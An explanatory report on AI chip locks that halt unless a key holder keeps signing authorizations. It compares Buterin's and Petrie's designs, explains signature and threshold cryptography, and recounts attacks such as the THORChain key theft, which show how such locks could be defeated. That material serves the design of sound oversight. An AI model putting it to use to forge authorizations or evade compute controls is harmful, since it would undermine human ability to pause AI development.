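# What an institution must be able to do to hold authorization keys for AI chips

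## What AI chip authorization keys are and what their holder has to do

An authorization key for AI chips is a secret number that an institution would use to sign permission for the chips to keep running. AI chips are specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100, on which companies train and run large AI models. Under proposals for such keys, each chip would have a lock that stops it unless it regularly receives a message signed with the key. The key's holder could therefore halt the chips by no longer signing these messages.

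Researchers have proposed such schemes to slow AI development worldwide if it turns dangerous, and to keep stolen or smuggled chips from working. No chip on sale appears to have one built in. The designers have written much more about the circuits than about the institution that would issue the signatures. That institution, the key holder, would have to produce signatures on time for years and keep everyone else from producing even one. Each signed message it issues is an authorization, valid for a limited time or a limited amount of work.

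### Digital signatures

A digital signature is a short string of data attached to a message. It shows that the message came from whoever controls a particular secret, called the private key, and that nobody has altered the message since. The holder uses the private key to make signatures and can freely publish a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature in a fraction of a second, but cannot use that key to make a new signature that passes the check. Unlike a handwritten signature, a digital one depends on every character of the message, so a signature copied onto a different message fails the check.

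A widely used method, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), shows why this works. Everyone agrees beforehand on a curve, a starting point *G* on the curve, and a rule for adding points. Adding *G* to itself *d* times gives another point, *Q* = *dG*. Computing *Q* from *d* is quick even when *d* has more than seventy digits, but no one has publicly shown a practical way to compute *d* from *Q* on existing computers. So *d* can serve as the private key and *Q* as the public key.

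To sign a message, the owner condenses it into a number *h*, picks a fresh secret number *t*, and computes the point *tG*, whose horizontal coordinate is *x*. The owner then computes

*s* = (*h* + *xd*) / *t*

in a form of arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed prime number. The signature is the pair (*x*, *s*). Someone checking it knows *Q* but neither *d* nor *t*, and computes the point (*h*/*s*)*G* + (*x*/*s*)*Q*. Since *Q* = *dG*, that point equals ((*h* + *xd*)/*s*)*G*, which is *tG*, and its horizontal coordinate comes out as *x*. If anyone has changed the message, *h* is different and the coordinates don't match. (The owner must never use the same *t* for two messages, because an outsider could then solve for *d*.)

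Anyone who can compute the private key *d* from the public key *Q* does not need to steal it. Security therefore depends on the mathematical assumption that this computation is difficult, and assumptions of this kind have recently come into some doubt. On 2 December 2026, US cybersecurity agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. The National Security Agency did not say which systems it meant, Paoletto (2026) reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026) for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they advised businesses to adopt newer algorithms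 quickly. A chip may stay in service for five years or more, so its designer has to choose an algorithm they expect to remain secure for that long.

### How a chip can depend on a signature

Under the proposals, an AI chip stops by itself unless a fresh authorization postpones the stop. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding down. The proposals use this design because a regulator's order to switch off can't reliably reach a chip in an unknown place, behind physical shielding, with no internet connection, as James Petrie points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025).

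The chip needs a copy of the public key and a meter that runs down as time passes or as the chip does work. A valid authorization tops up the meter, and the chip halts when the meter reaches zero. The chip holds no private key, so an owner who took it apart and read every transistor would find only the public key, which can't be used to sign authorizations. Nearly all the secrecy in the scheme therefore depends on the key holder.

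The signature on an authorization doesn't expire. An authorization signed in March would still pass the chip's signature check in June, so an owner could reuse the same one every week. The chip needs some way to recognise a stale authorization, and much of the difference between the designs is in how it does so.

### Buterin's proposal: one signature for every chip

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, advocates putting defensive technologies first. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) responded to an objection from the AI safety community that building defences is a fine plan if strong AI is half a century away, but that if it is only a few years away, somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down. His preferred remedy was legal liability for the harm that AI causes. He proposed the chip scheme as a fallback if liability proved too weak. It was meant to make it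 possible to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment.

Buterin would put a trusted chip into industrial-scale AI hardware but not consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would be a broadcast authorization, meaning that they would name no device and the same signed message would be valid for every chip. Either all the chips would run or none would. The chips could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can rewrite unnoticed, presumably to stop the signers from secretly giving a signature to a favoured owner.

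Buterin wants the rule to be all-or-nothing because he thinks militaries are the most likely culprits in an AI catastrophe, and he expects any ordinary safety law to exempt them. A legal order to shut down can acquire exceptions, but if a signature works everywhere, there is no practical way to authorize one data centre and not its neighbour. He similarly objects to export controls because they rest on trusting one's own side and not the other. He also sees the inconvenience of going online every week as an advantage, because it would discourage anyone from extending the lock to laptops.

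When the signers withhold a broadcast authorization, every chip with the lock stops. The cut in computing power is 90 to 99 percent, not 100, only because consumer machines and industrial chips made before the scheme began don't have the lock. A 90 percent cut therefore requires that locked chips already supply 90 percent of the world's computing power. Petrie notes that new AI chips take years to design and manufacture, and longer to displace the old ones. A key holder might have to sign punctually every week for several years before withholding a signature would have much effect.

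Buterin concedes that the scheme has flaws and can only be a stopgap, since in five years a laptop may do what takes a supercomputer today. He does not name the three bodies or explain who would instruct them. He has still kept to the general aim. On 17 December 2025 he replied to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted to halt the construction of large AI data centres. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025), he argued for preparing a 90 to 99 percent cut for a critical moment, and again distinguished very large clusters from consumer hardware. Asianet Newsable described the reply as a call for an emergency "pause button".

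### Petrie's proposals: a licence for each chip

James Petrie has published two designs that instead use per-chip licences, which are authorizations valid for only one chip or one circuit on a chip. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) sought a design that a chipmaker could deliver within about a year by updating firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. Its immediate purpose was to help enforce US export controls.

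A licence in the 2024 design is a small file with three entries: the chip's identification number, a serial number for the licence, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A regulator signs the file. When the chip starts up, or when its current allowance runs out, it looks in its memory for a licence and checks that

- the identification number matches its own;
- the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before;
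- the allowance is a sensible figure (not negative, for instance);
- the signature is valid under the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.

If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the serial number, adds the allowance to its meter and starts work. The meter counts down with each cycle, and the chip halts when it reaches zero. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and does no computing. The sample licence in Petrie's paper allows 10^15 cycles. At two billion cycles a second, about the speed of a current AI chip, that lasts just under six days, close to Buterin's week.

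The rising serial numbers prevent an owner from using a licence twice, but they depend on memory that the owner cannot reset to an earlier state. Petrie suggested that chips without such memory send out a request containing random data for the regulator to sign. The 2025 design makes this the normal procedure and moves the check from firmware into the circuitry.

In that design, thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks, sit throughout the chip, and each controls a simple operation that the chip needs to work. A block would take fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy about half a percent of a chip like the H100. Each block independently generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number for one-time use, and sends it out, probably by way of the chip's owner. The key holder signs a licence for that nonce and returns it. The block checks the signature with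 ECDSA, using a public key fixed in the circuit at the factory, and adds a set amount to its allowance of operations. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and drops by one with each operation. An old licence cannot be reused because it was signed for an earlier nonce, and with 2^128 possible values the block will in practice never generate the same nonce twice.

A broadcast authorization can't use a nonce this way, because every chip would send a different nonce and a single message cannot answer them all. Chips in Buterin's scheme would have to check that a message is fresh in some other way, such as by a week number in the message. With only a week number, though, an owner could leave a chip switched off for twenty weeks, save the twenty messages, and feed them in one at a time once a pause had begun. To prevent this, the chip would also need a clock that its owner cannot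 set back, or some equivalent. Buterin's short sketch does not cover this problem.

The key holder's work depends on whether authorization is broadcast or per-chip. A broadcast scheme needs 52 messages a year and no knowledge of who owns which chip. A per-chip scheme needs a register of chips and owners, a channel for requests, and far more signatures. Petrie's illustrative figures of a million chips, a thousand blocks on each, and two licences per block per day come to two billion signatures a day. But a per-chip scheme also lets the holder refuse particular chips. In Petrie's 2024 design, the regulator stops issuing licences for chips that inspectors find are missing. Buterin would count that selectivity as a defect, because a holder able to refuse one smuggler can also refuse one country or exempt one army. A per-chip key holder could stop all chips at once by refusing every request, and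 could promise to treat everyone alike, but equal treatment would depend on the holder's good conduct, whereas a broadcast scheme builds it into the chips.

### Deciding, signing and delivering

Authorizing AI chips means deciding whether they may run, producing the signature, and delivering it to the chips. These jobs require different abilities, and one institution doesn't have to do all three.

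Petrie's 2024 paper assigns deciding and signing to a regulator and lets the chipmaker distribute the finished licences from servers it already runs. The chipmaker should probably not decide, because refusing a customer is bad publicity and the company would be tempted to avoid it. The 2025 paper leaves the decision out of its scope but mentions domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement as candidates. Buterin's three bodies sign, but he doesn't specify whether they also deliberate each week or sign automatically until some other authority tells them to stop. The two arrangements would suit very different institutions, because a body that only signs needs reliable staff, secure rooms and clear instructions, while one that also decides needs expertise in AI and enough political standing to withstand unpopular decisions.

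Delivery requires the least trust because the chip checks the signature itself. A dishonest courier can delay or lose an authorization but cannot forge one. Petrie treats everything outside the security block as untrusted, and suggests using satellite links or even hand-carried storage devices if the network fails. A broadcast authorization is even easier to deliver because anyone can copy it and post it anywhere.

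### Wrongful and missed signatures

A key holder can fail in two ways. It can allow a wrongful signature, which is a valid signature made without proper authority because someone stole the key, or deceived or coerced the people who use it. It can also fail to produce an intended signature in time. A foolish decision by the proper authority to let chips run does not count as either failure, and neither does a deliberate refusal to sign, which the scheme exists to make possible. But the chips respond the same way to a refusal and to an accident, so if no signature appeared one week, governments could reasonably wonder whether a pause had begun. The key holder would need another trusted channel to tell them.

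If the private key is stolen or destroyed, the damage can be permanent. According to Petrie, a thief could issue unlimited valid licences and bypass the lock completely, while an attacker who destroyed every copy would disable the chips for good.

A key holder can fail by letting someone else use the key or by not signing when it should, and most of the obvious precautions against one failure make the other more likely. Keeping backup copies of the key in several countries, as Petrie recommends, protects against its destruction but gives a thief more places to try. Requiring several people or institutions to take part makes theft harder, but any of them may be ill, cut off or unwilling when a signature is needed. Having staff verify every instruction before they sign makes it harder for an impostor to fool them, but also makes them more likely to miss a deadline. A computer that signs automatically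 will rarely be late, but it will also sign for anyone who gains control of it.

The lifetime of an authorization involves the same trade-off. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection. Longer licences would allow more time for this, but they would also let chips run longer after somebody decides to stop them, up to a week with a one-week authorization and up to a month with a one-month authorization. A single wrongful broadcast signature would give every chip in the world the same extra time.

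Some measures protect the key against both theft and destruction. Petrie lists strict physical access controls and hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that store a key and sign with it without releasing it. An intruder who cannot reach the device can neither copy the key nor destroy it. Such measures are worth having under any scheme, but they don't determine how many copies, people or days the scheme should involve.

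In a broadcast scheme, late signatures and unauthorized ones are dangerous at different times. In ordinary weeks lateness is the main danger, because the holder intends to sign anyway and an unauthorized signature for that week would change little. During a pause the holder does not intend to sign, so it must prevent even one unauthorized signature for 52 to 104 consecutive weeks, while the owners of a lot of idle hardware badly want one. An institution that had spent years perfecting punctual signing would have to become very good at not signing almost overnight. The key must stay secret throughout, though, because a thief could take it before a pause and use it later. With per-chip licences, the holder faces both dangers every day, because it must serve lawful owners promptly and refuse smugglers.

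### What exists in December 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of an AI chip on sale that needs recurring authorizations, or of a law or treaty that requires them. A chipmaker could be developing such circuits without disclosing it, but published work in the field also suggests that the technology is still in development. Petrie proposed the 2025 design for future generations of chips, with major engineering and policy work still to do. In August 2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers still working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. In November, the AI researcher David Krueger argued in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) that a pause on AI is feasible but has to target the chips.

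Chipmakers already hold keys for signing firmware, which are easy to confuse with authorization keys. Nvidia's product documentation for the H100, which Petrie quotes, describes a component that authenticates the firmware before it lets the chip start. Nvidia signs each version of the firmware with a private key, and the chip will not load a version without a valid signature. The signature controls which firmware the chip starts with, but not how long the chip may run. It has no expiry date, so a chip with old firmware can keep working indefinitely unless someone has set it to reject that version. If Nvidia signed an update a week late, customers would simply get it a week late. We can therefore learn from Nvidia's experience about keeping a key secret, but little about meeting a deadline on which every chip depends.

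A licensing scheme can depend on the chipmaker's firmware-signing key as well as the regulator's key. In the 2024 design, the firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the chipmaker's signature protects it from tampering. Anyone with the firmware-signing key could therefore release firmware that trusts a different regulator or omits the licence check. Petrie warns that this key needs protecting as carefully as the regulator's own. A government that adopted the design would be relying on the chipmaker as a second key holder, even if the law didn't call it one. The 2025 design removes that dependence by fixing the regulator's public key in the silicon, but this makes the key pair much harder to replace if the private key leaks.

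## Splitting a signing key among several holders

If one institution holds the whole authorization key, a single burglary or a single corrupt director could be enough for a wrongful signature. The designers of chip locks would therefore make several parties cooperate. Buterin wants signatures from three international bodies, and Petrie recommends a quorum, meaning a minimum number of independent parties who must take part. There are three main ways to arrange this:

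- With secret sharing, the parties hold pieces of one key and put it back together whenever they need it.
- With a multisignature, each party has a complete key of its own, and the chip checks several signatures.
- With a threshold signature, the parties hold pieces of one key and jointly make one ordinary signature, without ever putting the key together.

Each can follow a *k*-of-*n* rule, under which any *k* of the *n* parties are enough.

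### Secret sharing

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for sharing a key that relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. His method is better than cutting the key's digits into three pieces. If the digits were cut up, losing one piece would destroy the key, and a thief with two pieces would have far fewer digits left to guess.

As a small example, suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*. The secret is the height of the line at *x* = 0. The arithmetic wraps around at 11, so 13 counts as 2 and 16 counts as 5. (Real keys use a prime number with more than seventy digits instead of 11.) Holder 1 receives *f*(1) = 10, holder 2 receives *f*(2) = 2, and holder 3 receives *f*(3) = 5.

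Holders 1 and 3 can now recover the secret. Between *x* = 1 and *x* = 3 the line goes from 10 to 5, a change of −5, which counts as 6. That change covers two steps, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from *x* = 1 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

The same calculation can be written as a weighted sum of the shares. The weights, λ₁ and λ₃, depend only on which holders take part. Here λ₁ = 3/(3 − 1) and λ₃ = 1/(1 − 3). In this arithmetic, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6, so the weights are 7 and 5. The sum is 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11.

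Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret from the number 10. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 10; if it were 1, the slope would have to be 9, and so on. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all eleven remain equally likely no matter how much computing power the holder has. If the rule requires three holders instead of two, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line. Larger quorums require a curve with more terms.

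With secret sharing, a machine has to hold the whole key each time it signs. Weekly authorizations would make this happen 52 times a year, and an intruder who copied the key even once could from then on sign without the holders. Secret sharing is better suited to backups, which nobody should need to open often.

### Multisignatures

For a multisignature, the chip stores a list of public keys and the number of them that must match a valid signature. Buterin proposes a 3-of-3 multisignature. Each of the three bodies could sign the week's message on its own equipment without contacting the others, and anyone could collect and deliver the signatures.

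Separate keys also limit the effect of a mistake. If one body runs faulty software, a thief may get that body's key but not the others. The bodies can also use different signature algorithms, so that a mathematical breakthrough against one would not let an attacker forge all the signatures. Petrie similarly suggests that security blocks within the chip rely on several algorithms, some of them resistant to quantum computers.

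### Threshold signatures

Threshold signatures are easiest to make with a method called Schnorr, a relative of ECDSA that uses the same kind of curve. As before, *d* is the private key and *Q* = *dG* is the public key. The signer picks a fresh secret number *t*, computes *R* = *tG*, and condenses *R*, *Q* and the message into a number *e*. The signer then computes

*s* = *t* + *ed*

and the signature is the pair (*R*, *s*). The chip checks that *sG* = *R* + *eQ*.

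This formula divides easily because the secrets are only added together or multiplied by the public number *e*. Suppose several holders have Shamir shares of *d*, and holder *i*'s share is *d*ᵢ. Each holder picks its own fresh secret *t*ᵢ and sends

*s*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ + *e* × λᵢ × *d*ᵢ

Adding these up gives a valid signature. The *t*ᵢ add up to some number *t*, and the λᵢ*d*ᵢ add up to *d*, as when the holders recover a Shamir secret. The total is *t* + *ed*, which is what a single signer with the whole key would compute.

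In the small example, suppose holders 1 and 3 pick 4 and 9 as their fresh secrets, and *e* is 2. Holder 1 sends 4 + 2 × 7 × 10 = 144, which counts as 1. Holder 3 sends 9 + 2 × 5 × 5 = 59, which counts as 4. The sum is 5. A single signer with the key 7 and the fresh secret 4 + 9 = 13, which counts as 2, would compute 2 + 2 × 7 = 16, which also counts as 5. Neither holder has revealed its share, because each share is masked by that holder's fresh secret.

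### FROST, step by step

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a complete protocol based on this sum. The document, RFC 9591, comes from an internet research body and is not a formal standard.

It assumes that the holders already have their shares. A trusted dealer could generate the key and hand them out, but the dealer would then know the whole key. Holders can avoid this through distributed key generation, in which everyone acts as a dealer at once. The security firm Trail of Bits explains a common version, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, in *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024). For a two-holder quorum it goes as follows:

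1. Each holder secretly picks a random line of its own.
2. It multiplies the two numbers that define the line by *G* and publishes the results, called commitments. They fix the line without revealing it.
3. It privately sends every other holder the height of its line at that holder's position.
4. Each recipient multiplies the number it received by *G* and checks the result against the commitments.
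5. Each holder adds up the numbers it has received, together with its own. The total is its share.

If three holders pick the lines 2 + 5*x*, 9 + *x* and 7 + 8*x*, the sum is 18 + 14*x*, which is 7 + 3*x* when the numbers wrap around at 11. The private key is again 7 and the shares are again 10, 2 and 5, but this time nobody has ever computed the 7. Anyone can compute the public key by adding the commitments to the three starting heights.

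To sign, the holders use a coordinator, who passes messages between them and needs no secrets. The first round can take place before anyone knows the message. Each participating holder creates two fresh secrets, *t*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ, and sends the coordinator *t*ᵢ*G* and *u*ᵢ*G*. In the second round, the coordinator sends everyone the message and the complete list of these commitments. Each holder confirms that its own commitments are on the list and condenses the public key, the message, the list and its own number into a binding factor, *b*ᵢ. It then replies with

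*s*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *e* × λᵢ × *d*ᵢ

and deletes both fresh secrets, because using them again could expose its share. The coordinator adds up the replies, checks the resulting signature and publishes it.

The binding factor prevents a forgery that works against the simpler sum. Without it, a dishonest holder could open many signing sessions at once and choose its own commitments based on the others'. It could then combine the honest holders' replies from different sessions into a signature on a message that none of them had approved. With the binding factor, each holder's reply depends on the message and all the commitments, so a reply from one session can't be used in another.

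Under FROST, a dishonest coordinator working with *k* − 1 holders cannot forge a signature, but it can easily prevent one from being produced. Any participating holder can do the same by sending a bad reply or none. The coordinator can identify a bad reply by checking it against a public counterpart of that holder's share, and then try again without that holder. An add-on called ROAST automates this by running several sessions at once, and needs at most *n* − *k* + 1 of them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023) reports a test with a 67-of-100 rule in which ROAST produced a signature in three seconds. That is fast enough for a weekly deadline, as long as a quorum of honest holders is online.

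Connolly and colleagues also recommend that each holder check what it is signing. This is important for AI chips because, without the check, the coordinator could get the holders to sign an authorization for a week in the middle of next year's pause, and requiring a quorum would not prevent it.

FROST can produce ordinary Ed25519 signatures, a widely used Schnorr type, so the chip needs no circuitry specific to FROST to check them. But Petrie's main design checks ECDSA signatures, which FROST cannot produce. A chipmaker that wanted the key holders to use FROST would have to build in a Schnorr checker from the start.

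### Why ECDSA is harder to divide

The ECDSA formula, *s* = (*h* + *xd*) / *t*, divides by a secret, *t*. If two holders have pieces *t*₁ and *t*₂ that add up to *t*, they can't each compute a reciprocal and add the results, because 1/(*t*₁ + *t*₂) is not 1/*t*₁ + 1/*t*₂. The formula also multiplies the private key by the reciprocal of *t*. The holders have only pieces of each, so the product includes terms that multiply one holder's secret by another's.

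Each pair of holders therefore has to turn a product of two secrets into a sum, without revealing either secret. THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies, gives an example in which one holder's secret is 4 and the other's is 23. The first encrypts 4 in a way that allows some arithmetic on the encrypted number, and sends it to the second. The second multiplies it by 23, adds a random 11 and returns the result, which the first decrypts to get 103. The second keeps −11, so their two numbers add up to 4 × 23 = 92, and neither has learned the other's secret. In a group where 12 of 18 holders must sign, every signer does this with the 11 others for each signature. The signers also have to prove to one another that their encrypted numbers are properly formed, and several of the worst flaws have been in those proofs.

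### Changing the shares and the holders

Holders of Shamir shares can replace them without changing the key. In a refresh, they jointly generate a random line that passes through zero and add it to the old one. If the random line is 4*x*, then 7 + 3*x* becomes 7 + 7*x*, and the shares 10, 2 and 5 become 3, 10 and 6. The secret is still 7 and the public key is the same. A thief who stole holder 1's share before the refresh and holder 3's after it would compute 7 × 10 + 5 × 6 = 100, which is 1 modulo 11 and unrelated to the secret. To steal the key, the thief must take a full quorum of shares between two refreshes.

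Resharing also changes the membership. Holders 1 and 3 have weighted shares of 4 and 3, which add up to 7. Each holder splits its weighted share among the members of a new group, as though it were a separate secret, and each new member adds up the pieces it receives. The new group can have a different size and a different quorum. The chips don't need updating, because the public key stays the same.

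The old shares still work after resharing, however, if enough holders keep them. Under a 2-of-3 rule, an expelled holder who kept its share can still sign with one former colleague who did the same. Holders cannot prove remotely that they have erased every copy of a share, so resharing relies on most of the old holders actually erasing theirs.

Erasing old shares too early is also dangerous. Kudelski Security's *Audit of ING's threshold ECDSA library and a dangerous vulnerability* describes four holders, A to D, who want to add a fifth, E. Signing takes any three holders. Suppose A tells B and E that the resharing succeeded but tells C and D that it failed. B erases its old share, while C and D discard their new ones. B and E now have only new shares, C and D have only old ones, and neither pair can assemble three matching shares without A. Aumasson and Shlomovits (2020), in *Attacks to deployed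 threshold signatures*, reported sabotage of resharing in software already in use.

The holders can prevent this by confirming that they all received the same messages before erasing anything. That is awkward for anonymous computers on the internet but should be manageable for a few institutions whose staff can meet in person. A holder that is offline during a refresh causes a similar problem because its share goes out of date. In *Proactive Threshold Wallets With Offline Devices*, Kondi, Magri and colleagues developed a protocol that lets absent holders catch up later and built a working version for groups in which any two members can sign.

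### Flaws in threshold software

On 15 May 2026 a thief took about $10.7 million from one of THORChain's five vaults. The vault's private key was divided among a group of computers run by different operators, and about two-thirds of the computers had to take part in each signature. THORChain had admitted the thief's computer to the group only two days earlier, and that computer ended up with the whole key.

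The thief exploited the encryption that the holders use to multiply their secrets. Each holder's encryption key is supposed to be the product of two large prime numbers, but the thief's was the product of seventeen small ones and one very large one. Each exchange then revealed the remainder when an honest holder's secret is divided by one of the small primes. Enough of these remainders identify a number. For example, 23 is the only number below 105 that leaves 2 when divided by 3, 3 when divided by 5, and 2 when divided by 7. THORChain estimated that about sixteen exchanges were enough to extract one holder's share. The thief made signing fail 864 times to force more exchanges.

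The attack needed two further bugs. One let the thief submit numbers far larger than the rules allowed, and the other made the honest holders' masks too weak to hide anything. The library's maintainers had fixed all three bugs in 2023 and 2024, but THORChain was running an older version. Its security team had judged each bug harmless on its own, and the network was already planning to move to a different protocol. Several audits had missed that the bugs could be combined. *One bad node* (Peterson 2026) reports that the network's own token also lost 26 percent of its value in the two days after the attack.

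The THORChain theft is worrying for AI chip keys because one participant defeated a rule that required about two-thirds of the group to sign. A serious key holder would choose its partners more carefully than THORChain, which lets anyone join who puts up enough money, but the reason to divide a key is that a partner might turn out to be hacked or corrupt. THORChain discovered the theft within minutes because money was missing. Someone who stole an authorization key could secretly sign authorizations and save them for use during a pause, with no missing money to reveal the theft.

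Hundreds of failed signatures would be conspicuous in a scheme that signs once a week. That would not protect against faster attacks. In TSSHOCK, a set of flaws that the security firm Verichains found in popular wallets and other products, a single malicious party could extract the full key after one or two signatures. Fireblocks' *BitForge* disclosure of 2023 covered related flaws at more than fifteen wallet providers. (Fireblocks sells a competing product, but it demonstrated the attacks on major open-source libraries.)

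Distributed key generation has had its own problems, some very simple. A Shamir share is the height of a line at the holder's number, and the height at zero is the secret. In wrap-around arithmetic, other numbers can be equivalent to zero, as 11 is in the small example. Unless the software checks for such numbers, a participant who claims one would receive the other participants' secrets. Trail of Bits' *Disclosing Shamir's Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs* (2021) reported that a library from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and most of the library's active offshoots, allowed attackers to use malicious numbers to steal keys or crash other participants' computers.

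In 2024 Trail of Bits disclosed another flaw in ten implementations, and this one affected FROST, including its reference implementation. During key generation, a dishonest participant could pick a curve with more terms than agreed. This secretly raises the quorum and can push it above the number of holders, so that nobody can ever sign. Counting the commitments each participant publishes prevents this. Trail of Bits warned that the same trick during resharing could destroy a key already in use, but it found no resharing software with the flaw.

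An authorization key with this defect would be a disaster if the defect were found only after a chipmaker had put the public key into a million chips. Making a test signature with each possible quorum before manufacturing starts would reveal it. The flaws that leak keys are harder to test for. Most of the known ones depend on the encrypted multiplication that threshold ECDSA needs and FROST doesn't, and THORChain's Schnorr-type keys were never exposed. That is a good reason to prefer FROST for a new chip, though any particular FROST program could still be unsafe.

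### Standards and post-quantum versions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is examining threshold schemes but has not yet standardised any. In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandao and Peralta, 2026) invited cryptographers to submit schemes for public analysis. NIST will then report on the candidates and may recommend next steps. Submitters must prove that their schemes withstand participants who break the rules (Brandao, 2025, *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call*). They must also argue that the schemes would withstand an attacker who chooses which participants to compromise while the protocol is running.

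Teams submitting threshold schemes to NIST first had to present a preview. By mid-October 2026 they had presented 60, including previews of FROST and several schemes for ECDSA. NIST planned to confirm the deadlines for full submissions only after the previews. Its own notes on threshold Schnorr signatures have been in draft since August 2022. A government that wanted an officially approved threshold scheme for its chips could wait years.

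The wait may be longer for post-quantum signatures, which chips might need because a large quantum computer could break both ECDSA and FROST. The main standard is ML-DSA, whose private key consists of many small numbers. On an elliptic curve, almost any number can be a private key, so holders can add random numbers together to make one. With ML-DSA, the totals have to stay small, and holders can't easily check that someone has contributed small numbers without seeing them. An ML-DSA signer also has to discard any attempt that would leak information about the key, and a group must do this without revealing the discarded attempt to its members.

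ML-DSA is lattice-based, and according to *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), every lattice-based threshold scheme that needs small secrets has this difficulty with key generation. In one version of the paper's own scheme, isolated hardware generates the key and distributes the shares, which makes it a trusted dealer. Another version takes five rounds, compared with two for FROST.

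But research is moving quickly. The previews on NIST's list include three threshold versions of ML-DSA (Mithril, Quorus and TALUS), one of Falcon, which is another lattice scheme, and two of hash-based signatures. Another entry, TORTL, covers distributed generation of both elliptic-curve and lattice keys. Mithril uses small shares, according to the title given in PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026*.

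Multisignatures avoid this problem because each holder can sign with standard ML-DSA software today, and the chip can check the signatures one by one. They are the safer choice for a chip designer who needs post-quantum signatures from several holders now.

### Which method suits AI chips

| | Secret sharing | Multisignature | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public keys in the chip | One | One per holder | One |
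| Signatures the chip checks | One | *k* | One |
| Can outsiders see who signed? | No | Yes | No |
| To replace a holder | Issue new shares | Change the list in the chip | Issue new shares |

A multisignature mainly adds to the storage a chip needs. The ECDSA checker takes up most of the 40,000 transistors in one of Petrie's security blocks, but the block could reuse the same checker for each signature in turn. An elliptic-curve public key takes about 256 bits in compact form, so nine of them need about 2,300. The smallest ML-DSA public key takes about 10,500 bits, and storing nine of those would need more transistors than the rest of the block. The designer could instead store a 256-bit fingerprint of each key and have the chip's owner supply the full key along with the signature. The extra signatures would be trivial for a weekly broadcast authorization, but in a per-chip scheme with two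 billion licences a day, a 5-of-9 multisignature would mean delivering ten billion signatures a day.

Multisignatures provide better accountability than threshold signatures. If a wrongful authorization appeared during a pause, a multisignature would show whose keys were used, so investigators would know where to start. A threshold signature looks the same whichever holders took part, even if a thief made it alone with a stolen key. A FROST coordinator can record who replied, but colluding holders could sign among themselves without the coordinator.

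Multisignatures make it hard to replace a holder. If the public keys are built into the silicon, an expelled holder's key remains valid for as long as the chip is in use. Under Buterin's 3-of-3 rule, if one body closed down and its key was lost, every chip would eventually stop for good. The chip could instead store its list of keys in memory that can be updated. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes devices that accept new rules only if enough of a named set of parties approve them, and a new rule can change who has to approve the next one. But an update mechanism gives attackers another way to tamper with the chip, which is partly why Petrie's 2025 chip design hardwires the keys.

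The two methods can be combined. Each of Buterin's three bodies could have its own public key in the chip and use FROST to divide the matching private key among its offices. The chip would then show which bodies had signed, and a body could replace an office without any change to the chips. A flaw like THORChain's in one body's software would give a thief only one of the three signatures, if the bodies didn't all run the same program. THORChain is considering a similar design, in which each vault would need two signatures from keys that use different cryptography. The combination would not help if a whole body disappeared, so the chips would still need either a rule that allows for a missing body or some way to change the list.

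## How many holders must sign

Under Buterin's three-of-three rule, each body can stop every chip by itself, either on purpose because it sees a danger or by accident because its signing machine has broken down. If any two of the three could sign, one breakdown would no longer stop the chips, but neither would one body's objection, and a thief would need only two keys.

### The odds of stoppages and thefts

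Suppose each holder fails to sign in one week out of 1,000 and has a 2 percent chance each year of having its key stolen. Suppose also that these events are all independent, and that the chips stop in any week without enough signatures. Nobody has run such a scheme, so the figures are only illustrative.

If each holder has a 99.9 percent chance of signing in a given week, a three-of-three scheme has about an 85.5 percent chance (0.999¹⁵⁶) of running for a year without a stop, because all three holders must sign in all 52 weeks. Under two-of-three, the chips stop only if at least two holders miss the same week. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million, each week. Requiring more signatures also makes theft less likely. If each key has a 2 percent chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets enough keys is 0.02³ under three-of-three, about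 3 × 0.02² under two-of-three, and 1 − 0.98³ under one-of-three.

| Rule | Yearly chance of an unwanted stop | Yearly chance that thieves get enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| Three-of-three | 14.5% | 0.0008% |
| Two-of-three | 0.016% | 0.12% |
| One-of-three | 0.000005% | 5.9% |

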